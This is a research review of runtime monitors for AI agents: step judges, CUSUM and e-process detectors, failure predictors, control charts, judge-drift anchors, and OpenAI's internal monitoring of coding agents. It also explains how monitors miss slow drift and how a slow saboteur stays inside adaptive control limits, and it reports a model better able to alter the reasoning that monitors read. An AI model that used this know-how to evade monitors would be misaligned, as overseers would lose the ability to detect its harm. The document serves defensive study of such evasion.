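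Giving a judge more steps also doesn't help if it checks for the wrong kind of problem. He et al. tested existing safety judges on agents that only appeared to make progress, for example by rechecking evidence without resolving the open question, or that kept working after they had finished. One judge received a single step, another a window of three steps, and a third the full record. Each detected almost none of these cases.

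Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to judge complete customer-service transcripts, and it did no better than chance (AUROC 0.433). Success in these tasks depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover to a human as a failed one. The internal-state score reached 0.787 on the same runs, but only 0.624 on failures without a tool error, in a partly different set of runs. A judge that could inspect the database would have the missing evidence, but it would cost more to run and would need to know what the user had asked for.

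## Experiments: running alarms on AI agents as they work

A monitor that runs alongside an agent has to decide whether to raise an alarm using only the steps so far. Researchers usually test this by replaying finished runs one step at a time, which shows whether and when the monitor would have raised an alarm. In most of these tests, the monitor is meant to catch runs in which the agent failed its task, so a false alarm is one raised during a successful run.

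### From verifier scores to a likelihood ratio

E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues, uses scores from an existing judge or process-reward model, which they call a verifier. Setting it up takes three steps.

The developer first collects a calibration set of complete runs, with a verifier score for each step and a label for whether the final answer was correct. The set has to include both correct and incorrect runs.

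The developer then uses half of these runs to train a series of small classifiers, one for each step number. The classifier for step *t* takes the first *t* scores and estimates the probability *f*ₜ that the run will succeed. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, Bayes' rule turns the estimate into a likelihood ratio:

*M*ₜ = ((1 − *f*ₜ)/*f*ₜ) × (π/(1 − π)).

This ratio is how much more probable the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6. Because each classifier takes all the scores so far as input, the method doesn't assume that they are independent. The classifier for step *t* is trained only on runs that reach step *t*, so if failing runs tend to last longer, reaching a late step counts as evidence of failure, whatever the scores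 are.

Finally, the developer calibrates the threshold on whole successful runs from the other half. This also compensates for errors in the estimated ratios. A threshold of 1/α, from Ville's inequality, is valid only if the ratios are exact. In the first version of the paper, this threshold raised too many false alarms at the lowest permitted false-alarm rates on chess games, which often last more than 50 moves. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors in long games. In short runs, the same threshold was far too high. With a permitted rate of 50%, it flagged only 4.5% of successful runs on a set of medical questions, where runs averaged 2.4 steps.

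### E-valuator's results

The revised paper covers three datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Three agents produced the runs. Aviary and OctoTools call tools, and their verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4 reasons step by step, and its verifier was a process-reward model. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70 when averaged over all steps.

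HotpotQA questions take several lookups to answer. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of the successful runs. The simplest alternative flags a run as soon as the verifier's estimate of the run's chance of success is below 40%. It caught 84% of the failures but flagged 60% of the successful runs.

A verifier's probability is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate even if it is accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the rest have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports both figures correctly. Flagging every run below 1% would flag about half of the successful runs, because the low-scoring group is so large that it produces about half of all successes.

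The HotpotQA comparison uses different false-alarm rates for the two methods. If the evidence in successful and failing runs followed normal distributions with the same spread, the raw score would catch about 60% of failures at a 31% false-alarm rate, 18 percentage points fewer than E-valuator. Sadhuka and colleagues also ran a fairer test by calibrating a threshold for the raw score on whole runs. The calibrated threshold controlled false alarms too, but on GSM8k, MMLU-Pro and AIME it caught as many failures as E-valuator or fewer. On HotpotQA, where runs averaged only 4.7 steps, E-valuator took an average of 3.2 steps to detect a failing run at the 40% setting, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated raw score.

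Sadhuka and colleagues quote detection rates for permitted false-alarm rates of 30% to 50%. The lowest permitted rate in their released software's example settings is 1%, ten times the example deployment's limit of 0.1%. Under the same normal assumption, a monitor that catches 78% of failures at a 31% false-alarm rate would catch about 3% at 0.1%.

Low rates also require more data than these experiments had. By default, the software reserves a tenth of the permitted rate for the chance of an unlucky calibration set, which is stricter than the usual 95% confidence. It then needs about 760 successful runs to set a threshold for 1%, and about 10,200 for 0.1%. MATH has 5,000 runs, of which 58% succeed. A fifth of the runs are used for calibration, and half of that fifth are used to set the threshold. This leaves about 290 successful runs, which is too few for a finite threshold even at 1%.

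An alarm can also halt the agent instead of calling a reviewer. On MATH, halting flagged runs saved 19% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 58% to 50%, because some of the halted runs would have succeeded.

### One cumulative sum per channel

E-valuator learns from labelled failures, which a developer may not have. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. It divides the record of each step into three channels: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent used and whether the tool returned an error.

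The monitor predicts each channel's values at the next step with an echo-state network, a recurrent network with fixed random connections and a fitted output layer. The step score is the largest squared prediction error among the channel's values, relative to the usual error in healthy runs and averaged over several networks. The monitor standardises this score, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the result to a CUSUM. If the scores are normally distributed and the allowance is half the shift the detector is designed for, this is equivalent to adding log-likelihood ratios.

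Each channel has its own cumulative sum (CUSUM), and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest one crosses the threshold, so quiet channels can't dilute a change in another. The threshold is based on the highest values in healthy runs and is typically set to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. In simulations, this arrangement mattered more than the choice of network. An ordinary trained recurrent network with the same CUSUMs did better than the echo-state network, but it took 68 seconds to fit, compared with 1.7 seconds for the echo-state network.

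The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, using three agent frameworks and Qwen, Llama and Gemini models. Dubey says in one passage that live agents used real tools in 770 of the runs, but in another that they did so in all 2,823. Most of the failures were planted, and detection depended heavily on the type of failure. Across nine datasets, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors, but at most 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document.

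Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless detector, which measures how far each step lies from the healthy average and ignores earlier steps. Among 1,002 planted failures, both caught 372, only the CUSUM monitor caught 273, only the memoryless detector caught 57, and neither caught 300. The CUSUM monitor's advantage grew with the time available:

| Steps left after the failure began | Advantage in detection rate |
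|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 |

Theory predicts this pattern for a detector that adds up evidence. Adding up evidence may not explain the whole difference, though, because the two detectors also score individual steps differently.

Abrupt changes of goal were fairly easy to catch, with detection rates of 66% to 86% on four of the five datasets that contained them. But every monitor based on prediction errors missed slow goal drift, a limitation that matters directly for detecting slow harm. If an agent's behaviour changes gradually, each step is still predictable from the last one, so the errors stay small and the CUSUM accumulates little.

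A language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted tool results. The CUSUM monitor caught every corrupted-result case in the same dataset. Dubey also simulated a monitor that calls the judge only when the CUSUM looks suspicious. With the judge's measured error rates, this monitor made 6% as many calls as judging every step and kept 43% of the detections.

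### New models and new tasks

The false-alarm rate of a healthy-run monitor is only as reliable as its calibration. Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen model, then tested it on a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the task was not too hard.

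Natural failures were also harder to detect than planted ones. Of 30 runs with no planted failure and more random sampling, 11 failed, seven of them because the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitors ranked failed runs above healthy ones no better than chance. Even after recalibration on runs with the same sampling setting, they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

Dubey then applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by systems of several cooperating agents that *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but at a 5% false-alarm budget it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would detect.

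The main reason is that most failing runs end soon after the mistake. In 61% of them, three or fewer steps remained, and the monitor caught none of these. Where at least nine steps remained, it caught 51%, compared with 17% for the memoryless detector, but only 53 of the 771 failing runs had that many steps left.

### Checks with almost no false alarms

Some failures break a rule that a short program can check. One of Dubey's checks uses the tool results to recompute any total the agent reports, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 successful runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of successes.

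Zero false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is much stronger for a third check, which tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts the upper limit at 0.16%, close to the example deployment's 0.1%. The check caught 46% of failures from corrupted data and 44% of loops, nearly always within one step of the onset, but none of the other planted types. Such checks require the developer to know in advance what a violation looks like.

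### A model that rereads the run after every step

The AgentForesight monitor is a language model with 7 billion parameters. After each step, it reads the whole run so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step and the agent at fault. Zhang and colleagues trained it to find the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They first trained it on pairs of histories that differ only by the step containing this error, then rewarded it for identifying the right step.

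AFTraj-2K has 2,272 runs, which average 11.5 steps. On the held-out test set, AgentForesight raised an alarm in 4 of 169 successful runs (2.4%) and 125 of 163 failing ones (77%). It identified exactly the right step in 97 of these.

This is far better than the CUSUM monitor's 4.8%, although Dubey used a larger part of the collection and excluded the shortest runs. AgentForesight learned from labelled errors in the same collection, and it can follow the agents' reasoning. A wrong deduction may be plain in the text as soon as an agent writes it down, so AgentForesight doesn't need evidence to build up first.

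Without this training, even much larger models raised too many false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 43% of the successful runs and GPT-4.1 flagged 86%. If errors are independent, an error rate of about 5% per step is enough to produce a 43% false-alarm rate over a run of average length.

By the same arithmetic, AgentForesight's false alarm rate would grow in longer runs. Its 2.4% per run corresponds to about 0.2% per step, which would give a rate of 19% in a run of 100 steps. The 2.4% is also uncertain, since 4 false alarms in 169 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 6%. AgentForesight's verdict is either to continue or to raise an alarm, so developers can't reduce false alarms by raising a threshold unless they turn the model's probability for each verdict into a score.

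Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 0.59 steps in locating the mistake. This error is the distance, in either direction, between the step the monitor identifies as the mistake and the true one, and it leaves out missed failures, so it is not a detection delay.

About two-thirds of the failures in AFTraj-2K were planted. AgentForesight scored 77 out of 100 for mathematics and 79 for coding on a combined measure of how often it names the right step. Most of the errors in those tasks were planted. It scored 49 on the remaining tasks, where most errors arose naturally. The gap fits Dubey's finding that natural failures are harder to detect, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

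### Predicting failure before the end

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predict whether a run will fail, but do not try to locate the mistake. They train a recurrent network on the final outcomes of past runs. After each step, the network updates its estimate of the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps (the horizon), or at any later time if the horizon is unlimited. They calibrate the alarm threshold on whole successful runs, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

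The test used about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks, with 39 language models. The last column of the table gives the average share of a failing run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Average steps | Horizon | False alarms | Failures caught | Share of run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.3 | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51% | 4% |
| WebArena | 9.3 | Unlimited | 9.1% | 66% | 40% |
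| τ²-Bench | 15.5 | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.5 | Unlimited | 10.8% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 32.4 | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | 32.4 | Unlimited | 10.1% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 36.9 | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | 36.9 | Unlimited | 10.9% | 88% | 62% |

A longer horizon gives earlier warnings, but also more missed failures on three of the four benchmarks. Detection rates alone don't measure how early an alarm comes. An older anomaly detector caught every failure on τ²-Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it raised the alarm.

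With an unlimited horizon, about 71% of the run was still ahead when the alarm caught a failure on TerminalBench. Some of these early warnings may come from recognising difficult tasks instead of bad behaviour. Every task in the test runs also appears in the training runs, so the network can learn which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents, and Dubey's results suggest that it could be much worse.

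Keeping a running state from step to step made little difference to how well a network ranked risky moments. The recurrent network, which keeps one, did slightly better than a network without one on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two, with average differences of at most 2.4 percentage points.

On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted 10% at every horizon and in all three training repetitions. The repetitions shared the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split could explain all of these results. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 successful calibration runs to enforce a limit of 0.1%. Only TerminalBench has that many, as the benchmarks' calibration sets contain between 136 and 1,111 successful runs.

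These systems' timing results can't be converted into one another. Sadhuka and colleagues count steps from the start of the run, Zhang and colleagues measure the error in locating the mistake, and Huang and colleagues report the share of the run remaining. None of these measures is the average number of steps between the start of harm and the alarm.

### Failed tasks and harmful runs

Labels based on task success don't measure harm, because an agent can fail harmlessly or do harm while completing its task. In the phishing run, the agent did everything the user asked, so such a label would count the run as healthy. A monitor trained on these labels could learn to treat that behaviour as normal. Zhang and colleagues state that "safe" in their collection means free of decisive errors, which differs from its usual meaning in work on AI alignment.

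Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of a retail customer-service agent against five rules, such as that refunds must go to a permitted account. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule.

Dubey ran the test closest to harmful behaviour, applying the CUSUM monitor to 604 runs from ATBench, a benchmark that labels runs as safe or unsafe. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the unsafe runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. However, the labels describe unsafe outcomes, not whether an agent was trying to avoid detection.

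Failure is also far more common than serious harm should be. About a third of τ²-Bench runs fail, so with an unlimited horizon, about 80% of PrefixGuard's alarms there would be correct. If only one run in 100,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 12,000 would be correct.

Most of the runs are too short to show how well these systems would detect harm that builds up slowly. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the mean rule catches 97% of the example's spread-harm runs, which last 100 steps. It would catch 48% at TerminalBench's average length of 37 steps, 8% at AFTraj-2K's average of 11.5, and about 2% at HotpotQA's average of 4.7. The high detection rates in these experiments therefore depend on failures that leave strong evidence within a few steps, or on false-positive rates far above 0.1%.

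## Experiments: gradual change and moving baselines

An agent that keeps a memory, receives new tools or works on changing tasks may behave differently a month after its operator calibrated the alarm threshold. A fixed baseline will eventually cause false alarms as the agent's behaviour legitimately changes, but updating the baseline to match recent behaviour can let harm that develops slowly go undetected. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, lists how to distinguish legitimate adaptation from adversarial drift as an open question.

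In the running example, a moving baseline can hide a large but gradual rise in scores. Suppose step scores rise by 0.0005 standard deviations per step, and a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 averages one false alarm per million steps. With a fixed baseline, it raises an alarm after roughly 800 steps. If the monitor instead subtracts the average of the last 200 scores, the baseline lags the current level by only about 0.05. The chance of an alarm within 10,000 steps is then roughly 6%, even though the scores rise by 5 standard deviations in that time. Whether the alarm at step 800 is correct depends on why the scores rose, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

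### Control limits that follow the process

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this dilemma in simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. Each agent is a GPT-4o-mini model with a store of questions and answers. At every iteration, each agent picks another, asks it five questions from a pool of ten and stores the replies. Only two of the ten questions have answers that change from time to time, but agents have to favour recent memories to stay accurate on them. Agents that didn't do so fell to about 20% accuracy on those two questions, the same as guessing.

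The monitor puts the questions to all the agents, converts their replies to embeddings and summarises the state of the whole group as one number per iteration. It then applies Shewhart control limits, which are

mean ± *k* × standard deviation,

with both quantities computed from a reference window of earlier values. A value outside the limits raises an alarm, and a smaller *k* makes the chart more sensitive. The fixed chart used iterations 100 to 300 as its reference window, and the adaptive chart always used the latest 200 iterations.

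With no attacker present, the group's normal learning moved the statistic below the fixed chart's lower limit, so the chart kept raising false alarms. The adaptive chart's limits moved with the group, so most values stayed inside them.

The researchers then turned one agent into a saboteur. From iteration 400 it sometimes answered with a fixed phrase instead of the real answer, and the other agents could store the phrase and pass it on. The probability of sabotage rose to 50% over either 100 or 800 iterations. Each version ran 100 times, as did a version without sabotage. To save money, these runs replaced the language model with a short program that retrieves and repeats stored answers. In a comparison, the program behaved much like the model.

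If the values are independent and normally distributed, Helm and colleagues' formula for a 200-step window gives a per-check false-alarm probability of 4.7% at *k* = 2, 0.31% at *k* = 3 and about one in 750,000 at *k* = 5. The fast attack produced a clear peak in alarms at all three settings. The slow attack produced fewer alarms at every setting, and at *k* = 5 its alarm rate was almost the same as with no attack. Only *k* = 5 is strict enough for the example deployment, which can tolerate a false alarm on about one step in 100,000.

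The slow attack also did more lasting damage. In runs with the real language model, an attack that built up over 10 iterations sharply reduced the other agents' accuracy, which then partly recovered. When the attack built up over 800 iterations, accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level, while the statistic stayed mostly within the adaptive limits.

### Why slow change escapes

The adaptive chart reacts only to the difference between the current value and the recent average. After a sudden, lasting shift, the 200-step reference window fills with shifted values, and the chance of an alarm falls. Once all 200 values come from after the shift, the alarm probability is exactly what it was before, so the chart has 200 steps to detect the shift.

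The important quantity for a gradual shift is how far the average lags behind the statistic. If the statistic rises in a straight line over 800 steps, the average of the last 200 values lags by about an eighth of the total rise. If it rises over 100 steps, the lag reaches three-quarters of the total rise. A trend also increases the standard deviation within the window, which widens the limits.

Helm and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. To displace the group's state by δ, the attackers need an expected number of false answers proportional to δ, which they can spread evenly over *L* windows. As *L* grows, the rate of false answers and the shift within any one window both fall towards zero. The alarm probability approaches the false-alarm rate, but the expected total displacement stays the same. The result holds for displacements up to a fixed ceiling, and reaching the target with high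 probability requires enough attackers.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that without an attack the statistic is independent and identically distributed over time, although natural drift is the reason for using an adaptive chart. The second is that each false answer has the same effect however rare false answers are. Agents that favour recent memories might replace a rare false answer with a correct one before it spreads. The simulated slow attack doesn't test this, because it ends with the saboteur giving false answers half the time.

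An attacker who moves slowly enough can also evade a CUSUM if its baseline moves. The CUSUM accumulates evidence while a shift enters the window, whereas a Shewhart chart discards it, but a slow shift leaves little evidence to accumulate. Helm and colleagues suggest running both charts, since a schedule that evades one may not evade the other.

They also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents with a pool of 500 questions. In one network, 100 saboteurs got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the other agents, and the chart raised alarms less often than in matched runs without saboteurs. With a pool of 50 questions, a single saboteur reached every other agent in networks of every size. In networks of at least 1,000 agents, this multiplied the alarm rate by 1.4 to 1.8. The increase was statistically significant, but an operator with no clean copy of the network for comparison would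 struggle to notice it.

### Does every monitor face this trade-off?

Helm and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can both tolerate genuine change and detect adversarial drift by every possible attacker. They prove this only for the fixed and adaptive charts. Whether it holds for other monitors depends on what information those monitors may use.

A frozen baseline helps only if the score itself responds to slow change. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots after 300 clean steps that served as a fixed baseline. The step score was the error of a model that predicts each reading from the previous one. Each setting had a critical drift rate. Detectors caught nearly every case well above that rate, but almost none well below it in the remaining 700 steps. No detector caught readings that drifted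 back and forth in a regular wave, even a large one. Slow corruption affects both the reading used for the prediction and the reading the prediction is compared with, which may be why the error barely changes. Dubey's monitor for language-model agents missed slow goal drift in a similar way.

A moving baseline, on the other hand, can be safe if the attacker controls only part of the data used to compute it. Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this case in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector flags any point further than a radius *r* from the average of *n* recent points. An attacker who sends points just inside the boundary moves the average by *r*/*n* each time, so moving it by five radii takes 5*n* points, or 5,000 if *n* is 1,000. If the detector keeps all past points, each new point moves the average less, and the same move takes about 147,000 points when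 the detector starts with 1,000. But it also adapts very slowly to legitimate change.

If the attacker supplies only a share ν of the points, the benign ones pull the average back. The two pulls balance at a displacement of

ν / (1 − ν) radii,

which is about 0.11 when ν is 10%. Kloft and Laskov prove that limits of this kind put a strict upper bound on what the attacker can gain. The bound offers no protection when the baseline comes from a single agent's own history, because that agent supplies all the points. A baseline pooled over many agents is safer, unless the others learn from the bad one, as they do in Helm and colleagues' simulation.

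Eight of the ten questions in that simulation have permanent answers, and normally functioning agents get nearly all of them right. Sabotage affects accuracy on these questions, but legitimate change doesn't. An operator who checked the replies against the known answers could therefore keep a fixed baseline without the false alarms that the fixed chart produced. However, a capable attacker might recognise the test questions and answer them honestly.

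A more general approach uses external labels. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes raising an alarm only when a chosen measure of risk has increased significantly, rather than whenever behaviour changes. Its sequential test compares this risk with a fixed reference level and controls false alarms without restricting how the data may shift. The test needs correct labels for some cases, but they can arrive late.

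For agents, an audit of randomly chosen runs could supply the labels. A monitor using these labels would tolerate any harmless change and would eventually detect a lasting increase in harm that auditors can recognise. The conjecture is therefore plausible for monitors that see only behaviour, but it does not hold in general for monitors that also have trustworthy outside information.

This requires a large number of labels. If 20 of the example deployment's 10,000 daily runs are harmful, reviewers who audit ten random runs a day will find one harmful run every 50 days on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) estimate the risk or the errors to reduce the number of labels needed. The operator then has to trust the estimates to stay accurate as the system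 changes.

### Decline from the first turn

Every baseline also needs an initial period of healthy behaviour, which the models tested in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* did not show. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each held 30 dialogues of 100 turns, in which they tracked information such as the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy averaged about 60% over the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in dialogues whose questions stayed easy throughout.

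The decline began at the first turn, so a baseline taken from the opening of a dialogue would already include part of it. The stable dialogues intended for calibrating the alarms declined in the same way, and in most configurations no threshold for accuracy kept false alarms within 5%. Signals that don't require the correct answer were no better. The similarity between repeated replies, for example, can be high when a model has lost track of the stock, because it can give the same wrong answer consistently. For GPT-4o-mini, this similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%.

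To test the detectors without this decline, the study replaced the conversation history with a verified summary of the current state, which kept accuracy at 65% to 71% after turn 20. It then changed question difficulty on a schedule. A CUSUM on accuracy, developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. The design was partly responsible for the missed dialogues, because the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A later version with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30 caught 14 of 18 for Llama, but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 stable dialogues.

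These detectors had the correct answer at every turn, so their results show that outside labels don't guarantee detection in a short stream. The study calculates the smallest drop from 80% accuracy that a single test on a 20-turn average can catch 80% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that drop is 24 percentage points for one dialogue and 5 points for 18 pooled dialogues. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the same formula gives about 37 and 9 points. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

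Pooling six dialogues at a time let a CUSUM detect all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two stable groups, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Both models are also well behind the current frontier, so newer ones may not lose track so quickly. Calibrating on declining dialogues is difficult regardless of the model.

### When the judge changes

When a language model judge supplies the scores, the judge can also drift. Its provider may update the model without notice, or a developer may edit its instructions, and the scores then shift even though the agent behaves as before. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates judge drift from changes in the agent's behavior by using *anchors*, items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores the anchors throughout monitoring. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change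 in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

Li used 200 anchors and had the judge rescore a randomly chosen one at every fifth position in the stream. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

If *q* is the average gap over all the anchors, measured before monitoring starts, an unchanged judge has an expected gap of exactly *q*. The monitor can then bet on lower gaps with the factor 1 + λ(*q* − *g*), as in the earlier probe example, choosing λ from past gaps only. This e-process detects a harsher judge, and a second one with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. Five scoring criteria require ten e-processes, and raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 10%.

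The tests used streams of 1,200 items, drawn from either assistant answers or summaries. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Li compared the e-process with a rolling *z*-test, which Li calls standard industry practice, and with a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM. All three used the same anchor scores, and each figure comes from 60 streams.

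| Detector | False alarms, answers | False alarms, summaries | Judge change caught, answers | Judge change caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling *z*-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The *z*-test allows a 5% error rate each time it runs, and it runs after every new anchor score, so its false alarms accumulate. The Page–Hinkley detector is a fairer comparison because its threshold accounts for repeated checks. It still missed most of the judge changes and, unlike the e-process, needed 60 stable streams for calibration.

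The e-process was slow, with a median delay of 498 items for answers and 555 for summaries. Keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 0.1% would require raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000. This doubles the required evidence on a log scale, so the delay would roughly double and exceed the 900 items that remain after the change.

Anchors take time and cost money. Li measures cost as a percentage of the price of having the strong judge score every item. Using a cheaper judge on all items costs 12.5%, using the strong judge on a random 30% of items costs 30%, and the anchors cost 20%. The total is roughly 64% once small variations between runs are included. People also have to score the 200 anchors in advance. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the total can fall to 21%, but the monitor then caught only 7% of the changes to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

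When both the main monitor and the anchors raise alarms, the operator has to decide whether the judge or the system has changed. Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the main alarm within a set waiting period, measured in items. In another test, a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, which looked like a decline in the system's quality. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule wrongly attributed the alarms to the system in 10 of 120 streams of answers and in none of the 120 streams of summaries.

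The rule also attributes the change to the judge when both have changed, so a real decline can stay hidden until the operator recalibrates the judge. If the standard for a good answer changes, people have to score the anchors again. For a monitor of agents, the anchors would be recorded steps with human suspicion scores. They would show whether the judge still scores suspicion the same way, but a change confined to one type of task would be harder to detect.

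### Learning what to look for

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates its scoring after every observation while keeping its reference data, a calibration set, fixed. The monitor estimates when a change may have occurred, trains a classifier to tell data before that point from data after it, and uses the classifier to score the next observation. It then subtracts the classifier's average score on the calibration set and feeds the difference into an e-detector, which starts a new bet at every step. The classifier may use all earlier observations but never the calibration set, because it could learn quirks of that set and produce false evidence of a change. The guarantee on the average run length is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 items were enough in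 the simulations.

In one version, a language model proposes the features to monitor. For restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience rose from 52% to 88%, it arrived at questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. This monitor detected the change sooner than the fixed monitors with the same required average run length, including one that was given a description of the true change in advance. That description predicted poorly how the embeddings would move.

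Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes that an AI system drafts from doctors' conversations with patients. They compared a rheumatology department's notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones. Among other changes, the language model detected that doctors had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material less often. Many of the rheumatologists said the notes had improved.

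The monitor raised an alarm about an improvement because its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, and a legitimate change violates that as much as a harmful one does. A description of the change makes the alarm easier to judge, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the change matters.

The tests also used abrupt changes, which are easier to learn than slow ones. With gradual drift, early and late observations differ little at first, so the classifier has little to learn from. A small calibration set also limits detection. The average of 30 independent benign scores has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, so a lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations could be an error in the baseline.

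## Observation: alarms and reviews in deployed AI systems

Operators of a deployed system can count alarms and measure how much time reviewers spend on them. They can also calculate precision after investigating the alarms, but they can't count the harmful runs that raised no alarm.

Random audits of unflagged runs can find harm that the monitor missed, but they seldom do when harm is rare. If one run in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor misses half of the harmful runs, reviewers who audit ten unflagged runs a day will find a miss about once every 55 years. Developers therefore also test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic do this for monitors that review finished work. These tests measure the detection rate only for the kinds of harm that someone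 thought to include.

A fall in the number of alarms is also ambiguous, because it could mean less misbehaviour or a lower detection rate. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many higher-severity flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also far better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read. It followed instructions to alter reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

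### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and written reasoning, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. Because the monitor judged a whole run at once, it had no step scores to add up.

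SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 90 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 10,000 to 90,000 runs, a rate of about 0.01% to 0.001%. It raised about seven alerts a day, fewer than the ten false alarms in the example, although OpenAI's agents complete at least six times as many runs. Even if every alert were false, the false-positive rate at this severity would be at most about 0.01%. It is probably well below that, because many of the alerts came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked misbehaviour.

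So a monitor can achieve a very low false-positive rate on real traffic, at least if it reads whole runs and raises alarms only for fairly serious cases. It is much less clear how much harm the monitor misses at that rate. It covers 99.9% of the coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from bespoke or local setups. Across tens of millions of runs, the uncovered 0.1% amounts to at least 10,000, ten times the number of alerts.

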